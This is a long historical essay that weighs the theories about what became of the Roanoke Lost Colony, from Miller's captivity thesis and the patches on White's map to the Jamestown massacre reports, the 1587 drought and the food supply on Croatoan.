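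In *Roanoke: Solving the Mystery of the Lost Colony* (2000), the ethnohistorian Lee Miller also argues that a small group went to Croatoan, while the main body went to live with the Chowanoke. In her account, the colonists infected their hosts with European diseases, and the deaths upset the balance of power in the region. A people from further west, whom the coastal Algonquians called the Mandoag, then attacked the weakened Chowanoke and captured the surviving colonists. Miller identifies the Mandoag with the Eno and believes that they traded the captives onward as slaves, which scattered them across the interior.

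Parts of this view have some support from the 1580s. Harriot noticed that people began dying in many towns soon after the English visited. Estes, drawing on Lane's account, notes that Skiko had once been a prisoner of the Mangoaks, Lane's name for the Mandoag, so the Mandoag had taken at least one important captive from the Chowanoke before the colonists arrived. The same account describes them trading up the Roanoke River for a metal Lane hoped was copper, so they had long-distance contacts.

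But no record from the years after 1587 describes an epidemic among the Chowanoke or a Mandoag attack on them. Miller's account of the colonists' captivity relies on the Jamestown reports, which the English collected second-hand two decades later. The identity of the captors is also uncertain, since Estes takes the Mangoaks to be the people later known as the Tuscarora. *The colony that disappeared*, a review in The Irish Times, asked whether colonists had ended up as slaves in Native copper mines and answered, "I don't know; nor does Lee Miller." The blogger benedante (2011) found some of Miller's ideas convincing but called others "wildly speculative".

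Miller also blames Sir Francis Walsingham, the Queen's Secretary of State, who ran a large network of spies, for stranding the colonists. She argues that he wanted to ruin Raleigh and arranged with Fernandes, Stafford and others to maroon them on Roanoke, and that the plot then delayed their relief until he died in 1590. She reached this conclusion partly by ruling out the Earl of Leicester, Sir Christopher Hatton and Lord Burghley, a method that can identify a culprit only if there was sabotage.

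There are good reasons to doubt Miller's theory of a plot. Walsingham had invested a considerable amount of his own money in Raleigh's voyages. Fernandes allowed White, the person most likely to demand help for the colony, to go home with the fleet. The dates also fit the theory poorly, because White's ships left England on 20 March 1590, before Walsingham died on 6 April. War, privateering and shortage of money explain the delays well enough without a plot.

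The objections about Walsingham do not affect her account of the colonists' fate, because the Mandoag could have captured them just as easily if an impatient pilot, rather than a conspiracy, had stranded them.

### The patches on White's map

The best-known evidence for an inland move comes from *La Virginea Pars*, White's watercolour map of the coast from Chesapeake Bay to Cape Lookout. Brent Lane, a business scholar at the University of North Carolina and a board member of the Foundation, had kept a print of it on his wall for seven or eight years, according to UNC Alumni. He was puzzled by two small paper patches on the map. He told Waggoner that Raleigh had needed it to impress investors and the Queen, but it "had patches on it like a hand-me-down".

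In November 2011 the Foundation asked the British Museum, which owns the map, to look under the patches. At first it was more interested in the southern patch, because Horn and his colleagues were trying to locate the town of Secotan. CrimeReads' *Roanoke*, an extract from a 2018 book by Lawler, describes what the curators Kim Sloan and Alice Rugheimer saw when they placed the map over a strong light. Under the southern patch White had drawn a shoreline and a village in slightly different positions, so that patch was an ordinary correction. The northern patch, at the head of Albemarle Sound, covered a red four-pointed star outlined in blue. Sloan recognised it as a symbol for a fort and told Rugheimer that they had probably just found "the intended site of the Cittie of Raleigh".

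The museum could not remove the patches without risking a tear, so its staff photographed the map in infrared and ultraviolet light. The blue around the star resembled the paint on the coastlines, which suggests that White drew the star himself. The ultraviolet images also showed a second fort, faintly outlined on top of the patch, perhaps in invisible ink made from urine. Horn says that the second fort is smaller and has lines around it that represent palisades, so he takes it to be a fortified settlement.

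The Foundation and the museum announced the discovery in Chapel Hill on 3 May 2012. UNC Libraries' *Early map of Virginia reveals plans for a fort* (2012) reports that Horn pointed out that the symbol's position matched White's fifty miles. He told Waggoner that the map was "conclusive proof" that the colonists had moved west, but in the Colonial Williamsburg interview he described his explanation as open speculation. The museum's catalogue note, reproduced in Wikimedia Commons' *Drawing, print study, map*, says only that the hidden symbol "might have represented a fort".

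It probably did represent a fort, but that doesn't show that anyone built it. Lane's men could have built a small outpost there in 1585–86, but no account of their expedition mentions one, and archaeologists have not found one.

A plan is more likely, and it may have been Lane's. In 1586 he wanted to send part of his company up the Chowan on the way to Chesapeake Bay, and a fort near the river's mouth would have helped. Horn thinks White drew the first symbol that year, either for such an outpost or for one that Lane's men had meant to build. In his reconstruction, White then took the map to Roanoke in 1587, and the second symbol records the colonists' decision to settle at the same spot. This fits the evidence, but nobody has dated either symbol closely enough to test it. The museum dates the whole map only to between 1585 and 1593.

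The patch may have been a correction. Watercolour is hard to paint over, so artists often stuck paper on top of a mistake, and Sloan first assumed that White had done so here. If he was deleting a plan that the English had dropped, the patch would count against the site. But a simple deletion does not explain why someone drew another fort on top. Many researchers suspect that White was hiding the location from Spain, which was looking for the colony. That would explain both the patch and the invisible ink, but Sloan told Lawler that without more documents nobody can know why White covered the symbol.

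None of these readings supports Horn's phrase "conclusive proof". White never learned where the colonists went. At most he could have marked on his map where they intended to go, and his narratives already say that they intended to go inland. The symbol does make the head of Albemarle Sound a more likely destination than other places fifty miles from Roanoke. Horn also deserves credit for choosing Salmon Creek before anyone had looked under the patch. However, he and White both relied on what Lane's expedition had learned, so their agreement is less striking than it appears.

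The symbol can't identify a particular site, because White did not draw it to scale. The map is 478 millimetres high and covers at least 160 miles of coast, so each millimetre represents about a third of a mile. A mark five millimetres wide would cover a square of roughly 1,800 acres. Estes estimates that the fort, if it existed, lies somewhere under about 1,200 acres, including a golf course. Brent Lane told UNC Alumni that the area to search covers tens of thousands of acres. Sites X and Y are about six millimetres apart at this scale, so a slip of White's brush could have moved the symbol from one to the other.

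## The view that the colonists were killed or died, and the Jamestown reports

David Beers Quinn also thought that the colony had split, but he believed that the main group went north and was killed. He argued that most of the colonists moved in September 1587 to the southern shore of Chesapeake Bay, perhaps near Skicoac, a town on the Elizabeth River. Their hosts were the Chesepians, an Algonquian people whose land included what is now Virginia Beach. In Titus's summary of the theory, the two groups lived together peacefully until late April 1607, when three English ships entered the bay with the settlers who founded Jamestown. Wahunsenacawh, the ruler whom the English called Powhatan, controlled most of the region's peoples. His priests had warned him that these newcomers would destroy his nation if they established themselves, and he feared that they would unite with White's colonists.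 He therefore had the colonists and the Chesepians killed.

An American Heritage article calls this the most widely accepted modern theory but goes on to dispute Quinn. In *The 'Lost Colony' Found* (2001), Parramore disagreed with Quinn on some points and added to his findings on others.

### The case for the Chesapeake

Several facts support Quinn's destination. Raleigh had ordered the colony to Chesapeake Bay, and it stayed on Roanoke only because of the quarrel with Fernandes. The English already knew the area, since some of Lane's men had travelled north to the Chesepians in the winter of 1585–86, according to Virginia Places' *Chesapeake in Virginia*. The Elizabeth River is about 65 miles from Roanoke in a straight line, not too far from White's figure of fifty.

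In July 1603 the English captain Bartholomew Gilbert tried to enter the bay to find the people Raleigh had left "neere those parts" in 1587, according to a narrative of the voyage quoted in Linguistic DNA. Wind and high seas kept the ship out, and a few days later Native people killed Gilbert and his landing party somewhere along the coast. His search is weak evidence of where the colonists were, since he may have known only where Raleigh had meant them to go.

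The theory also explains why the Jamestown settlers never met any of the colonists, even though the settlers landed near where Quinn thought the colonists had lived. Wahunsenacawh did conquer the Chesepians, and Virginia Places dates the conquest to around 1607. From 1609, English writers said that he had killed the Roanoke colonists at about the time the Jamestown fleet arrived.

The timing is hard to work out. The fleet reached Cape Henry, at the mouth of the bay, on 26 April 1607. A group of Indians attacked the first landing party as it returned to the ships and wounded two men. John Smith, who was with the fleet, later described the attackers as the people of "Chesipiack". The attack is surprising if these people had lived happily with English families for twenty years, as supposed. Wahunsenacawh's men may already have taken over the area, but in that case he had acted before the ships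 arrived, and fear of an alliance with the new settlers can't have been his reason. If he acted after he heard of the ships, his men destroyed a whole people and about a hundred English within some twenty miles of an English fleet without anyone aboard noticing.

Titus puts the massacre after the ships' arrival, while NC Anchor puts it shortly before. The earlier date is possible if the prophecy alone was enough to alarm Wahunsenacawh. Virginia Places suggests another possible motive, unrelated to the Roanoke colonists. In 1603 an English captain killed the chief of the Rappahannock and carried off some of his people, and Wahunsenacawh may have expanded his territory to prepare for more such visitors.

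Quinn's case for a massacre therefore depends on the Jamestown reports, and none of the men who wrote them had met a Roanoke colonist.

People in England had already taken positions on whether the colonists were alive, for reasons that had little to do with evidence. Raleigh could maintain his claim to Virginia as long as nobody proved them dead. According to NCpedia, he said he had sent several expeditions to find them, but the one that sailed in 1602 spent its time gathering sassafras, a valuable medicinal plant, well south of Croatoan. Ananias Dare's son John, who had stayed in England, could inherit only if his father was dead. A 1594 petition to have Ananias declared dead succeeded in 1597.

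### What John Smith heard

Smith, a soldier and a member of Jamestown's governing council, was the first to write down news of people who might be the colonists. In December 1607 he was exploring a river west of Jamestown when Opechancanough, Wahunsenacawh's brother, surrounded him with two hundred bowmen and took him prisoner. Smith gave his captor a compass and talked about the earth and the stars. According to Smith's *A True Relation of Such Occurrences and Accidents of Note* (1608), Opechancanough in return described "certaine men cloathed at a place called Ocanahonan", who dressed like Smith.

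Early in January 1608 Smith met Wahunsenacawh, who confirmed the story and described a country called Anone, with plenty of brass and houses with walls like English ones. One garbled sentence gives travelling times to the Mangoaks, the Chowanoke and Roanoke, so Smith's informants seem to have been thinking of what is now North Carolina.

The chief of the Paspahegh, on whose land Jamestown stood, gave a third report. He told the English that many men wore such clothes at Panawicke, beyond Roanoke, and agreed to take two Englishmen there. The English landed him on the south side of the James River, but he returned three or four days later without going any further. Smith decided that he had tricked them "for rewards".

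There are also good reasons for caution about the other two reports. Smith lied to Wahunsenacawh, telling him that the English had come ashore only because they were fleeing Spanish ships. Wahunsenacawh told Smith about a great salt sea five to eight days beyond the falls of the James, but no such sea exists. Smith had been in the country for only eight months and may have misunderstood much of what he heard. Wahunsenacawh also mentioned people in short coats, far to the north, who came in ships like the English ones. He therefore knew of other Europeans, and the clothed men in the reports need not have been Raleigh's colonists.

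Smith had reasons to bring back interesting news. Two of his companions had died on the expedition, and his rivals at Jamestown wanted to remove him from the council over their deaths. He defended the journey partly by saying that he had hoped to find "matters of worth" to encourage investors in England. The London editor of the printed book, who signed himself I.H., admitted that the manuscript had reached him at second or third hand and that the names of places and peoples were especially likely to be wrong. The book spells Ocanahonan three ways, and one voyage up the James is dated four days before the fleet arrived.

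The earliest Jamestown reports describe living men. When Smith spoke to Wahunsenacawh, the supposed massacre would have happened only about eight months earlier, yet Smith recorded no mention of it. Wahunsenacawh had an obvious reason to keep quiet, since he wanted the English to live on his river and make hatchets and copper for him. His silence is therefore weak evidence that he was innocent, but the conversations Smith recorded do not support the massacre theory.

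In the summer of 1608 Smith sent a letter and a sketch map of the region to England. The original map is lost, but Pedro de Zúñiga, the Spanish ambassador in London, obtained a copy and passed it to King Philip III. Historians have known this copy, now called the Zúñiga map, since 1890. A note next to a place called Pakrakanick reads, "Here remaineth four men clothed that came from Roonock to Ocanahawan."

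The note connects the clothed men with Roanoke more directly than anything in *A True Relation*. Smith may have learned more by the summer, or he may have drawn the obvious conclusion from what he already knew. The note names no informant, and a copy made for a foreign ambassador is not a reliable guide to spelling or position. Smith sent out two search parties, but neither found the colonists. The searchers also found no physical proof of the colonists' fate (National Geographic, 2018).

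### The Virginia Council's instructions of 1609

The claim that Wahunsenacawh had killed the colonists first appears in London in May 1609, in the Virginia Council's orders to Sir Thomas Gates, the new governor of Jamestown (available on Project Gutenberg). The Council, which directed the colony from England, wanted him to move the main settlement to Ohonahorn, a town on the Chowan River four days' journey south of Jamestown. One advantage of the site was that it was near Peccarecamicke, where the Council told Gates he would find "foure of the Englishe alive". Raleigh had left them in the country, and they had escaped "the slaughter of Powhaton of Roanocke" when the Jamestown colonists first arrived. A chief called Gepanocon, an enemy of Wahunsenacawh, was protecting them.

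Part of this plainly comes from Smith. Ohonahorn looks like his Ocanahonan, Peccarecamicke looks like the map's Pakrakanick, and the number of survivors is the same. Only the slaughter, the chief and some details about nearby copper mines are new. Nobody knows where the Council got them. They may have come from Machumps, Wahunsenacawh's brother-in-law, who had recently arrived in England, or from a later letter by Smith, though there is no evidence that he wrote one.

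The Council certainly had a use for a story that made Wahunsenacawh a murderer, since the same orders told Gates to take him prisoner or force him to pay tribute, and to seize his priests and, if necessary, kill them. But the Council did not mention the slaughter in either passage. It wanted the priests removed because they hindered the conversion of the people to Christianity, and it distrusted Wahunsenacawh because "he loved not our neighbourhood". If the Council had invented the massacre to justify these measures, it would probably have cited it there.

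The orders were also confidential, and the Council mentioned the slaughter only in a practical note about where to look for survivors. "One of these were worth much labour," it wrote, presumably because someone who had lived in the country for twenty years could guide and interpret. This suggests that the Council believed the story, though it could not check it from London.

Gates could not check the report for some time either, because his ship was wrecked on Bermuda. When he reached Jamestown in May 1610, the colony was close to collapse after a winter of starvation. The English did send an expedition to the Chowan, but no record of what it found survives.

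### Strachey's slaughter and seven survivors

William Strachey gave the fullest account of the massacre. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *William Strachey (1572–1621)*, he was secretary of the Jamestown colony in 1610 and 1611 and had bought two shares in the Virginia Company, which owned the colony. He finished his history of Virginia in 1612, after returning to England. The Company did not publish it, and it stayed in manuscript until 1849. A University of North Carolina teaching page, *Rumors of the Lost Colony in Jamestown* (2008), reproduces three of the history's passages on Roanoke.

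In one of these, Strachey wrote that Wahunsenacawh, on the advice of his priests, had ordered the men, women and children of Roanoke killed. He wrote that they had given Wahunsenacawh no offence and had lived peacefully for "twenty and od yeares" among Native people outside his territory. Strachey did not name those people or the place where they lived.

A second passage describes the towns of Peccarecamek and Ochanahoen, where people lived in two-storey stone-walled houses that English people who had escaped the slaughter had taught them to build. At Ritanoe, a chief called Eyanoco had kept seven of the English alive to beat his copper: four men, two boys and a young woman. In the third, Strachey defends the English occupation of Native land and asks whether the English could be blamed for drawing their swords if the inhabitants turned on them, as they had on the colony at Roanoke.

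None of these passages mentions the Chesepians. Elsewhere in the book, Strachey reported that Wahunsenacawh had attacked the Chesepians because his priests had predicted that a nation would arise from Chesapeake Bay and threaten his rule. He did not mention the Roanoke colonists there. Quinn connected the two stories. His inference is reasonable, because both involve advice from priests and killings ordered by Wahunsenacawh, and the Chesepians had been outside Wahunsenacawh's territory until he conquered them. NC Anchor, however, presents the combined version as Strachey's own account and does not mention that his book never makes the connection.

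The geography fits Quinn's version rather badly. Strachey wrote of a slaughter "at Roanoak", although the settlement there had been empty since at least 1590. He may have used the name for the colony wherever it was, as Quinn's version requires. Strachey also wrote that survivors fled up the Chowan River. They could have reached it from the Elizabeth River, since Smith thought the neighbouring Nansemond River came within a day's journey of Chowanoke. But the Chowan is a more natural escape route for people already living on Albemarle Sound, where supporters of an inland settlement place them.

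Strachey credited his description of the stone houses to Machumps. According to Colonial Williamsburg, Machumps was also his source for the account of the colonists living peacefully among Native people. Machumps was a relative of Wahunsenacawh and had no obvious reason to accuse him falsely of killing English families, which makes his testimony more credible. But Strachey also recorded Machumps as saying that people caught apes in the mountains. North America has no wild apes, so either Machumps was embroidering or Strachey misunderstood him.

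Strachey's account is also less independent of the 1609 instructions than it appears. Strachey and Machumps both reached Jamestown in May 1610 with Gates, who was carrying the instructions. The names Gepanocon and Eyanoco may be versions of one chief's name. If Machumps was the Council's source as well as Strachey's, he was the only source for a slaughter until Purchas wrote.

Strachey had more to gain from the story than the Council did in 1609. He was a shareholder defending the colony against critics who questioned its right to the land. He reported that King James would spare Wahunsenacawh and take revenge only on the priests. The Council had recommended seizing or killing the priests three years earlier, on religious grounds, so Strachey's version gave an existing policy a better justification. He may still have been honestly repeating what he had heard.

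Many readers have wanted the young woman to be Virginia Dare, who would have been nineteen in the spring of 1607. A note in an 1860 volume, reproduced in Mitchell's *Roanoke Island's Lost Colony*, argues that only she or the other baby born in 1587, the Harvie child, could have been a young maid by then. But the young woman could equally well have been born after White left, in 1590 for example. The two boys in the same party must have been born after he left, because a boy who sailed in 1587 would have been a grown man twenty years later. If Strachey's list is accurate, its most interesting implication is that the colonists were still having children after they left Roanoke.

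The first of the Dare Stones, which a tourist said he had found near the Chowan River in 1937, also describes an attack that left only seven survivors. The message is supposedly from Virginia Dare's mother, but anyone could have taken the number from Strachey's book. Dozens of later stones were exposed as a hoax in 1941, and the first has never been authenticated.

### Purchas and the confession

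The last important report dates from 1625. Samuel Purchas, an English clergyman who collected travel narratives, wrote in *Virginia's Verger* that Powhatan had confessed to Smith that "hee had beene at their slaughter" and had shown him some of the colonists' utensils. If true, this would be much better evidence than anything in Strachey, because it would come from the man responsible and be supported by physical objects.

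Purchas wrote three years after the Powhatan attack of 1622. The Virginia Company wanted to reassure investors, and its writers argued that the attack justified a war of extermination. Purchas claimed that the Native people had forfeited their land by shedding English blood, and he cited the attack on Grenville's fifteen men, the killing of White's colonists and the attack of 1622. His argument therefore relied on the colonists having been murdered, and the confession was his only evidence that they were. The anthropologist Helen Rountree dismisses the work as "an anti-Indian polemic".

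Smith never mentioned a confession in his books. His silence in the early years can be explained, because I.H. left out parts of Smith's 1608 manuscript that he thought should stay private, and in 1609 the Council ordered that letters from Virginia be sealed and sent to it first. But Smith published a long history of the colony in 1624, when English readers would have wanted to read about a confession. He left it out of that book too, although he reused material from a Company account of the 1622 attack.

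Smith and Purchas knew each other, so Purchas may have heard something from him in conversation. Even if he did, Wahunsenacawh could have been boasting to frighten a dangerous visitor. The utensils could have come from trade, a wreck or the Spanish mission of Ajacán, which had stood near the bay in the 1570s. Smith described Wahunsenacawh's mats, pearls and bows in some detail after his visits in early 1608, but he mentioned no old English goods. Purchas's claim therefore adds very little to the case for a massacre.

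### Survivors in the same reports

Supporters of the massacre theory and supporters of dispersal both use these reports, because those from before 1625 that mention a slaughter also mention people who escaped it. The Council reported that four of them were living under a chief's protection. Strachey reported seven at Ritanoe, and others who had taught two towns to build houses. Horn and Miller could therefore use the same texts to trace colonists through the interior. The places are hard to locate, but Mitchell tentatively puts Strachey's towns near Clarksville, Virginia, well over a hundred miles from Roanoke Island.

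The Jamestown reports describe both a killing and survivors, and it is difficult to accept one and reject the other. The evidence for survivors is slightly stronger, because Smith had heard of clothed men before anyone wrote about a slaughter. The survivors may have been captives, but captives could become members of an Algonquian town.

In the massacre theory, too, the colonists lived peacefully with a host society for a long time. In Strachey's version, they had lived "intermixt" with Native people for about twenty years when Wahunsenacawh's men attacked. Quinn's theory thus describes a life much like the one supporters of absorption propose, but with different hosts and a later attack. It conflicts with the Croatoan view mainly on where the largest group went.

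### Drowning, Spanish attack, hunger and disease

The colonists could also have died much earlier, in ways that left no report. Some have suggested that they tried to sail home and drowned. White left them a pinnace and some boats, and in 1590 the boats were gone. But the pinnace was too small to carry everyone. The one White used off Hatorask in 1587 took about forty men on a short trip to Roanoke, and an Atlantic crossing would also have required weeks of food and water. The colonists could have built another vessel. Strachey and his shipmates built two on Bermuda and reached Virginia in them, but they were a ship's company and needed nearly a year. Colonists leaving for England would have had no reason to carve CROATOAN on the post.

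It is much easier to believe that some of the colonists died than that all of them did. The survivors of Grenville's party left Roanoke in a boat in 1586 or 1587 and nobody saw them again. In 1590 seven of White's companions drowned when a boat overturned on a sandbar. If the colonists moved to Croatoan or up the sound in overloaded boats, they could have lost a dozen people in one accident.

Spain had a motive for attacking the colony, since the English could have used it as a base for raids on Spanish treasure fleets. According to NC Anchor, documents from a Spanish archive show that a raiding party reached Roanoke in June 1588 and found the settlement already deserted. Spanish officials were still looking for the colony as late as 1600, which they probably would not have done if their own forces had destroyed it.

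The Spanish visit also helps date the colonists' departure. If the raiders reached the settlement itself and not just the nearby shore, the colonists had left within ten months of White's sailing. In that case, the *Brave* and the *Roe*, the two small relief ships of that spring, would probably have found nobody at Roanoke even if they had crossed the Atlantic.

Hunger and disease are the most plausible causes of heavy losses, and Jamestown shows how quickly they could kill settlers. Jamestown began with about as many people as White's colony. About forty-six of them had died by 10 September 1607, a little over four months after the landing, and Smith wrote that the living could hardly bury the dead. He thought that the rest survived largely because their Native neighbours brought them corn. The Roanoke colonists had arrived late in the summer with few supplies, during a severe drought.

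The comparison with Jamestown is inexact because Jamestown stood on a marshy site that the Council called unwholesome, and Lane's company had survived a hungry spring on Roanoke. But if a third or half of the colonists died in their first winter, any host town would have found it easier to feed the rest. Theories about where the colonists went should probably assume a group of fewer than 115 people.

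### What the empty settlement rules out

The English had found the bones of one of Grenville's men on the island in 1587, so White would probably have noticed any bones on the surface when he returned in 1590. He mentioned no bones or burned houses. This makes it very unlikely that attackers killed most of the colonists inside the settlement, or that an epidemic killed them so fast that nobody was left to bury the dead.

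A series of deaths over the first winter is still possible. The colonists would have buried people who died of hunger or fever, and three years of weeds could easily have hidden the graves from men who were not looking for them. Archaeologists may never find any graves, because some of the site is probably under water. The north shore of Roanoke Island, near the settlement, lost 928 feet to erosion between 1851 and 1970.

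White mentioned no bodies at Roanoke, but that also isn't evidence of what happened to the colonists after they left. They could have been attacked on the way, died in a bad winter on Croatoan or been massacred in 1607, and he would have found Roanoke in the same state.

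## Whether Croatoan could have fed the colony

Supporters of dispersal argue that the Croatoan could not have fed a hundred extra people during a drought. Horton and Dawson think the island had plenty of food. If there was too little, the whole colony cannot have moved to Croatoan and stayed there.

### The drought

The main evidence for the drought comes from bald cypress trees in southeastern Virginia. Dennis Blanton, an archaeologist at the College of William and Mary, was studying Jamestown when he noticed John Smith's remark that the local people seemed to be holding back corn. According to The Seattle Times' *Tree Rings Reveal Clues To Mystery Of Missing Colonists* (1998), Blanton suspected a drought and asked the tree-ring laboratory at the University of Arkansas to check. David Stahle and his colleagues found that 1606–12 was exceptionally dry around Jamestown. They also found a shorter,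 more severe drought two decades earlier, though they had not been looking for one to explain Roanoke. The abstract of their 1998 article, on the University of Arkansas' *The Lost Colony and Jamestown Droughts*, describes 1587–89 as the most extreme drought in 800 years. The worst single growing season was 1587.

Bald cypress rings record rainfall even though the trees grow in swamps. Stahle, Burnette and colleagues (2012) explain why in *Tree-ring analysis of ancient baldcypress trees and subfossil wood*. Warm swamp water holds little oxygen below the surface, so the trees keep their fine feeding roots near the top. Even a small fall in the water level can leave those roots short of moisture, and the tree then grows a narrow ring. Ring width mostly follows rainfall from March to July. Researchers match the patterns of wide and narrow rings in living trees and old logs to give each ring a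 calendar year. They compare recent rings with weather records to learn how to estimate drought from ring width.

The tree-ring dates are very secure, but the estimates of drought severity are less so. When Stahle and colleagues used cypresses from Georgia and Florida to reconstruct rainfall, ring widths accounted for about 40 per cent of the year-to-year variation. The summer of 1587 was very probably dry, but its exact rank among 800 summers is uncertain. The rings are also a poor guide to rain after July, when late-planted corn was still growing.

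The trees grew along the Blackwater and Nottoway rivers, according to NOAA's *Stahle et al. 1998 Jamestown-Roanoke Climate Reconstructions*. These rivers meet at the North Carolina border, about 120 miles northwest of Buxton. Stahle's team used the trees to estimate average conditions across a large part of eastern Virginia and North Carolina, so the estimates cannot show whether a few thunderstorms saved the corn on Hatteras.

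Later work also indicates that the region was dry. In *A comparison of drought information in early North American colonial documentary records*, the historian Sam White (2019) checked early colonists' accounts against the North American Drought Atlas, which draws on 1,845 tree-ring series. The atlas shows a major drought across eastern North Carolina in 1585–88. Its estimates for that state are among its most reliable, but it does not cover Roanoke Island. The atlas probably includes some of the same Virginia cypresses, so it is not a fully independent check.

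Two independent written accounts describe drought. One of Lane's men reported that corn withered in an extraordinary drought in 1586 and that local people asked the English to pray for rain. At St. Augustine in Florida, about 500 miles from Croatoan, the Spanish governor wrote that people could not sow maize in 1588 because of a "very great drought". Sam White's claim that the Roanoke colonists suffered famine in 1587 goes beyond the evidence, because no account of the colony survives from after its governor left that August.

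### What the Croatoan said about their corn

The only direct statement about food on the island that year comes from John White, who wrote that the Croatoan asked Stafford's men not to "gather or spill any of their corne, for that they had but little". The wording suggests that at least some of the corn was still in the fields. Harriot wrote in *A Briefe and True Report of the New Found Land of Virginia* that people planted from the middle of March to the end of June and that corn ripened in ten to fourteen weeks. By late July the Croatoan could have eaten an early crop and been waiting for a later one, so "little" may mean either a bad harvest or a low point between harvests.

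The Croatoan also had reason to protect their corn from the English even in a good year, after what Grenville's and Lane's men had done to their neighbours' supplies. They were not starving, since they feasted Stafford's party once it promised to leave the corn alone.

The Croatoans' trip in August to harvest the abandoned fields at Dasamongueponke, some fifty miles away, is better evidence of a shortage. They might have gone in a good year too, but the trip suggests that their own fields did not give them all they wanted. But some of the crops at Dasamongueponke were ripe and others were still ripening, so the drought had not destroyed every crop on the coast.

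### Fish, shellfish and game

Horton calls Hatteras "an incredibly fertile place". In a talk in Hatteras village reported by Coastal Review, he said it was hard to imagine starving there. His team has dug up fish scales, oyster shells, the bones of turtles, deer and birds, and remains of corn and peas, but no wheat. These finds are good evidence that the island's people had a varied diet, but much weaker evidence of how many people the island could feed in the winter of 1587, because the layers Horton has excavated run from thousands of years BCE to about 1750.

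Harriot describes much the same foods and gives their seasons. Sturgeon and herring were plentiful from February to May, and swans and geese came in winter. People caught fish in reed traps or speared them from boats, and gathered oysters, mussels, scallops and crabs in the shallows. A dry summer would have harmed these foods less than it harmed corn, though it could still have affected some. Sturgeon did not swim up the James in the drought of 1610, perhaps because the river had become too salty.

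Small groups of Englishmen had already lived on Croatoan. Coastal Carolina Indians reports that 32 men from the 1585 fleet spent twenty days there before Grenville arrived. Stafford's twenty men followed in 1586, and the National Park Service notes that Lane meant them to live on oysters and other shellfish. These stays are a good precedent for a small party waiting for ships, but a weak precedent for feeding the whole colony, since 115 people need about 42,000 daily rations for a year, compared with 640 for 32 men over twenty days.

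### How much corn the colonists needed

By a rough estimate, 115 people eating 2,000 kilocalories a day each would need about 84 million kilocalories a year. If half came from maize, at 3,600 kilocalories a kilogram, they would need about 11.7 tonnes of it, or 460 modern bushels of shelled corn. A party of twenty would need about 2 tonnes, or 80 bushels.

The energy value of maize is well established, but the other figures are assumptions. Two thousand kilocalories a day is low for a group of mostly working men, and using 2,500 would raise every result by a quarter. Deaths in the first months would lower the results. Nobody knows what share of the Croatoan diet was maize, so half is only a convenient middle value.

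The yield matters most, but nobody measured it on Croatoan. Ten to twenty bushels an acre is a cautious range for hand-hoed, unmanured fields. American farmers with ploughs averaged only about 25 bushels in the late nineteenth century. Harriot, however, wrote that an acre produced at least 200 London bushels of corn, beans and peas together, five times a very good English wheat crop. He also wrote that a plot 25 yards square, about an eighth of an acre, would feed one man for a year. At 2,000 kilocalories a day, that plot would need to yield only about 60 bushels an acre, roughly a third of his first figure.

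| Assumed yield | Land for 115 people | Land for 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bushels an acre | 46 acres | 8 acres |
| 20 bushels an acre | 23 acres | 4 acres |
| Harriot's 25-yard plot (about 60 bushels an acre) | 7.4 acres | 1.3 acres |
| Harriot's 200 bushels an acre | 2.3 acres | 0.4 acres |

Harriot's larger figure is hard to believe for a whole field. He described people planting four grains in each hole, with the holes a yard apart, or about 19,000 seeds an acre, and said each grain multiplied at least a thousandfold. At roughly 0.3 grams a kernel, that would give some 230 bushels an acre, but only if every seed grew into a heavily laden plant. He may have scaled up the results of a small, well-tended trial. He was also writing for investors, to answer returned colonists who had spoken badly of the country. His figures are best treated as an upper limit for good soil in a good year,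 and 1587 was a bad year. If drought halved the lower yields in the table, the whole colony would have needed 46 to 92 acres.

The half of the diet that did not come from maize amounts to 1,000 kilocalories a person each day, or about a kilogram of lean fish or a hundred medium oysters. For 115 people, that is 115 kilograms of fish or more than 11,000 oysters every day. The Croatoan, with their traps and boats, might have caught that much extra fish during the spring runs. It is much harder to see how they could have kept this up all winter, or how colonists new to the coast could have gathered that much themselves.

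### The island's people and the first winter

Nobody counted the Croatoan, but the sizes of other towns allow a rough estimate. Harriot's figures for the strongest chief he dealt with average at most about 45 fighting men per town. If a quarter or a fifth of the people were fighting men, an average town had about 200 inhabitants. Swindell's estimate for Mettaquem is half that or less. White mentioned only one town when he described Stafford's visit, though Horton has also identified important sites at Hatteras village and on Ocracoke, the next island. The Croatoan population could therefore have been from about a hundred to several hundred.

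If there were 200 Croatoan, the whole colony would have increased the number of people to feed by more than half, and a party of twenty by a tenth. On the same assumptions about diet and yield, 200 people would already have been farming 40 to 80 acres. No one has mapped those fields, so the acreage is only a calculation.

The island had room for more fields. Modern Hatteras Island covers about 21,000 acres, and 46 acres is a very small part of that, even if most of the island is beach, dune and marsh. The colonists probably had enough labour too. Harriot thought one man could prepare and tend a plot 25 yards square in less than 24 hours' work, provided it had grown corn before. At that rate, 46 acres would take about 8,500 hours, or 107 hours each for eighty adults. Clearing new ground would take longer, but the colonists could have done that too if they had seed and a full season.

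The ships arrived in 1587 three weeks after the end of the planting season Harriot described, so the colonists could not have harvested their own corn before about June 1588. For the nine months after White left, they would have needed about 345 bushels from somewhere else. They had the provisions the ships unloaded and the crops they took from Dasamongueponke, but White did not record the quantity of either.

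If a Croatoan town of 200 normally grew just enough for itself, about 800 bushels, and the drought halved the crop, the town would have had 400 bushels for its own people. The whole colony would have needed nearly 400 more. Twenty colonists would have needed 60 bushels, which a friendly town might have been able to spare by eating more fish.

It is therefore unlikely that all the colonists moved to Croatoan in the autumn of 1587 and lived mainly on their hosts' food. But Evans goes too far in saying that the land could not have supported them. They could have stayed on Roanoke until their provisions ran low and moved in the spring, when the herring were running and they could plant. They could also have spread out among several towns on the islands. Dawson's claim that they were well fed is no better supported than Evans's, because the food remains from Cape Creek cannot show how much anyone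 ate in those years.

The drought is also a problem for the view that most of the colonists went inland. The sampled trees grew along the Blackwater and Nottoway, which join to form the Chowan about forty miles north of Salmon Creek. They were much closer to Mettaquem and the Chowanoke towns than to Croatoan, so the evidence for a bad harvest is stronger for those towns. People there had better access to deer, nuts and freshwater fish, but less to the oysters and sea fish that a dry summer would have affected least. The food shortage is a good reason to think that the colonists split up, but a weak reason to think that most of them went west.

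## Whether the European objects come from residents or from trade

Archaeologists have found European objects at Cape Creek, the site of a Croatoan town at Buxton on Hatteras Island, and at Sites X and Y, at the western end of Albemarle Sound. Horton and Dawson think that colonists brought many of the objects at Cape Creek, and Luccketti thinks the same about the pottery at Sites X and Y. Both could be right if the colony split up, but an English object in a Native town does not prove that English people lived there. For example, PBS North Carolina describes a copper earring from Roanoac, a village on Roanoke Island whose people left in 1586. They probably got it as a gift or in trade from the explorers of 1584 or from Lane's men, before White's colonists sailed.

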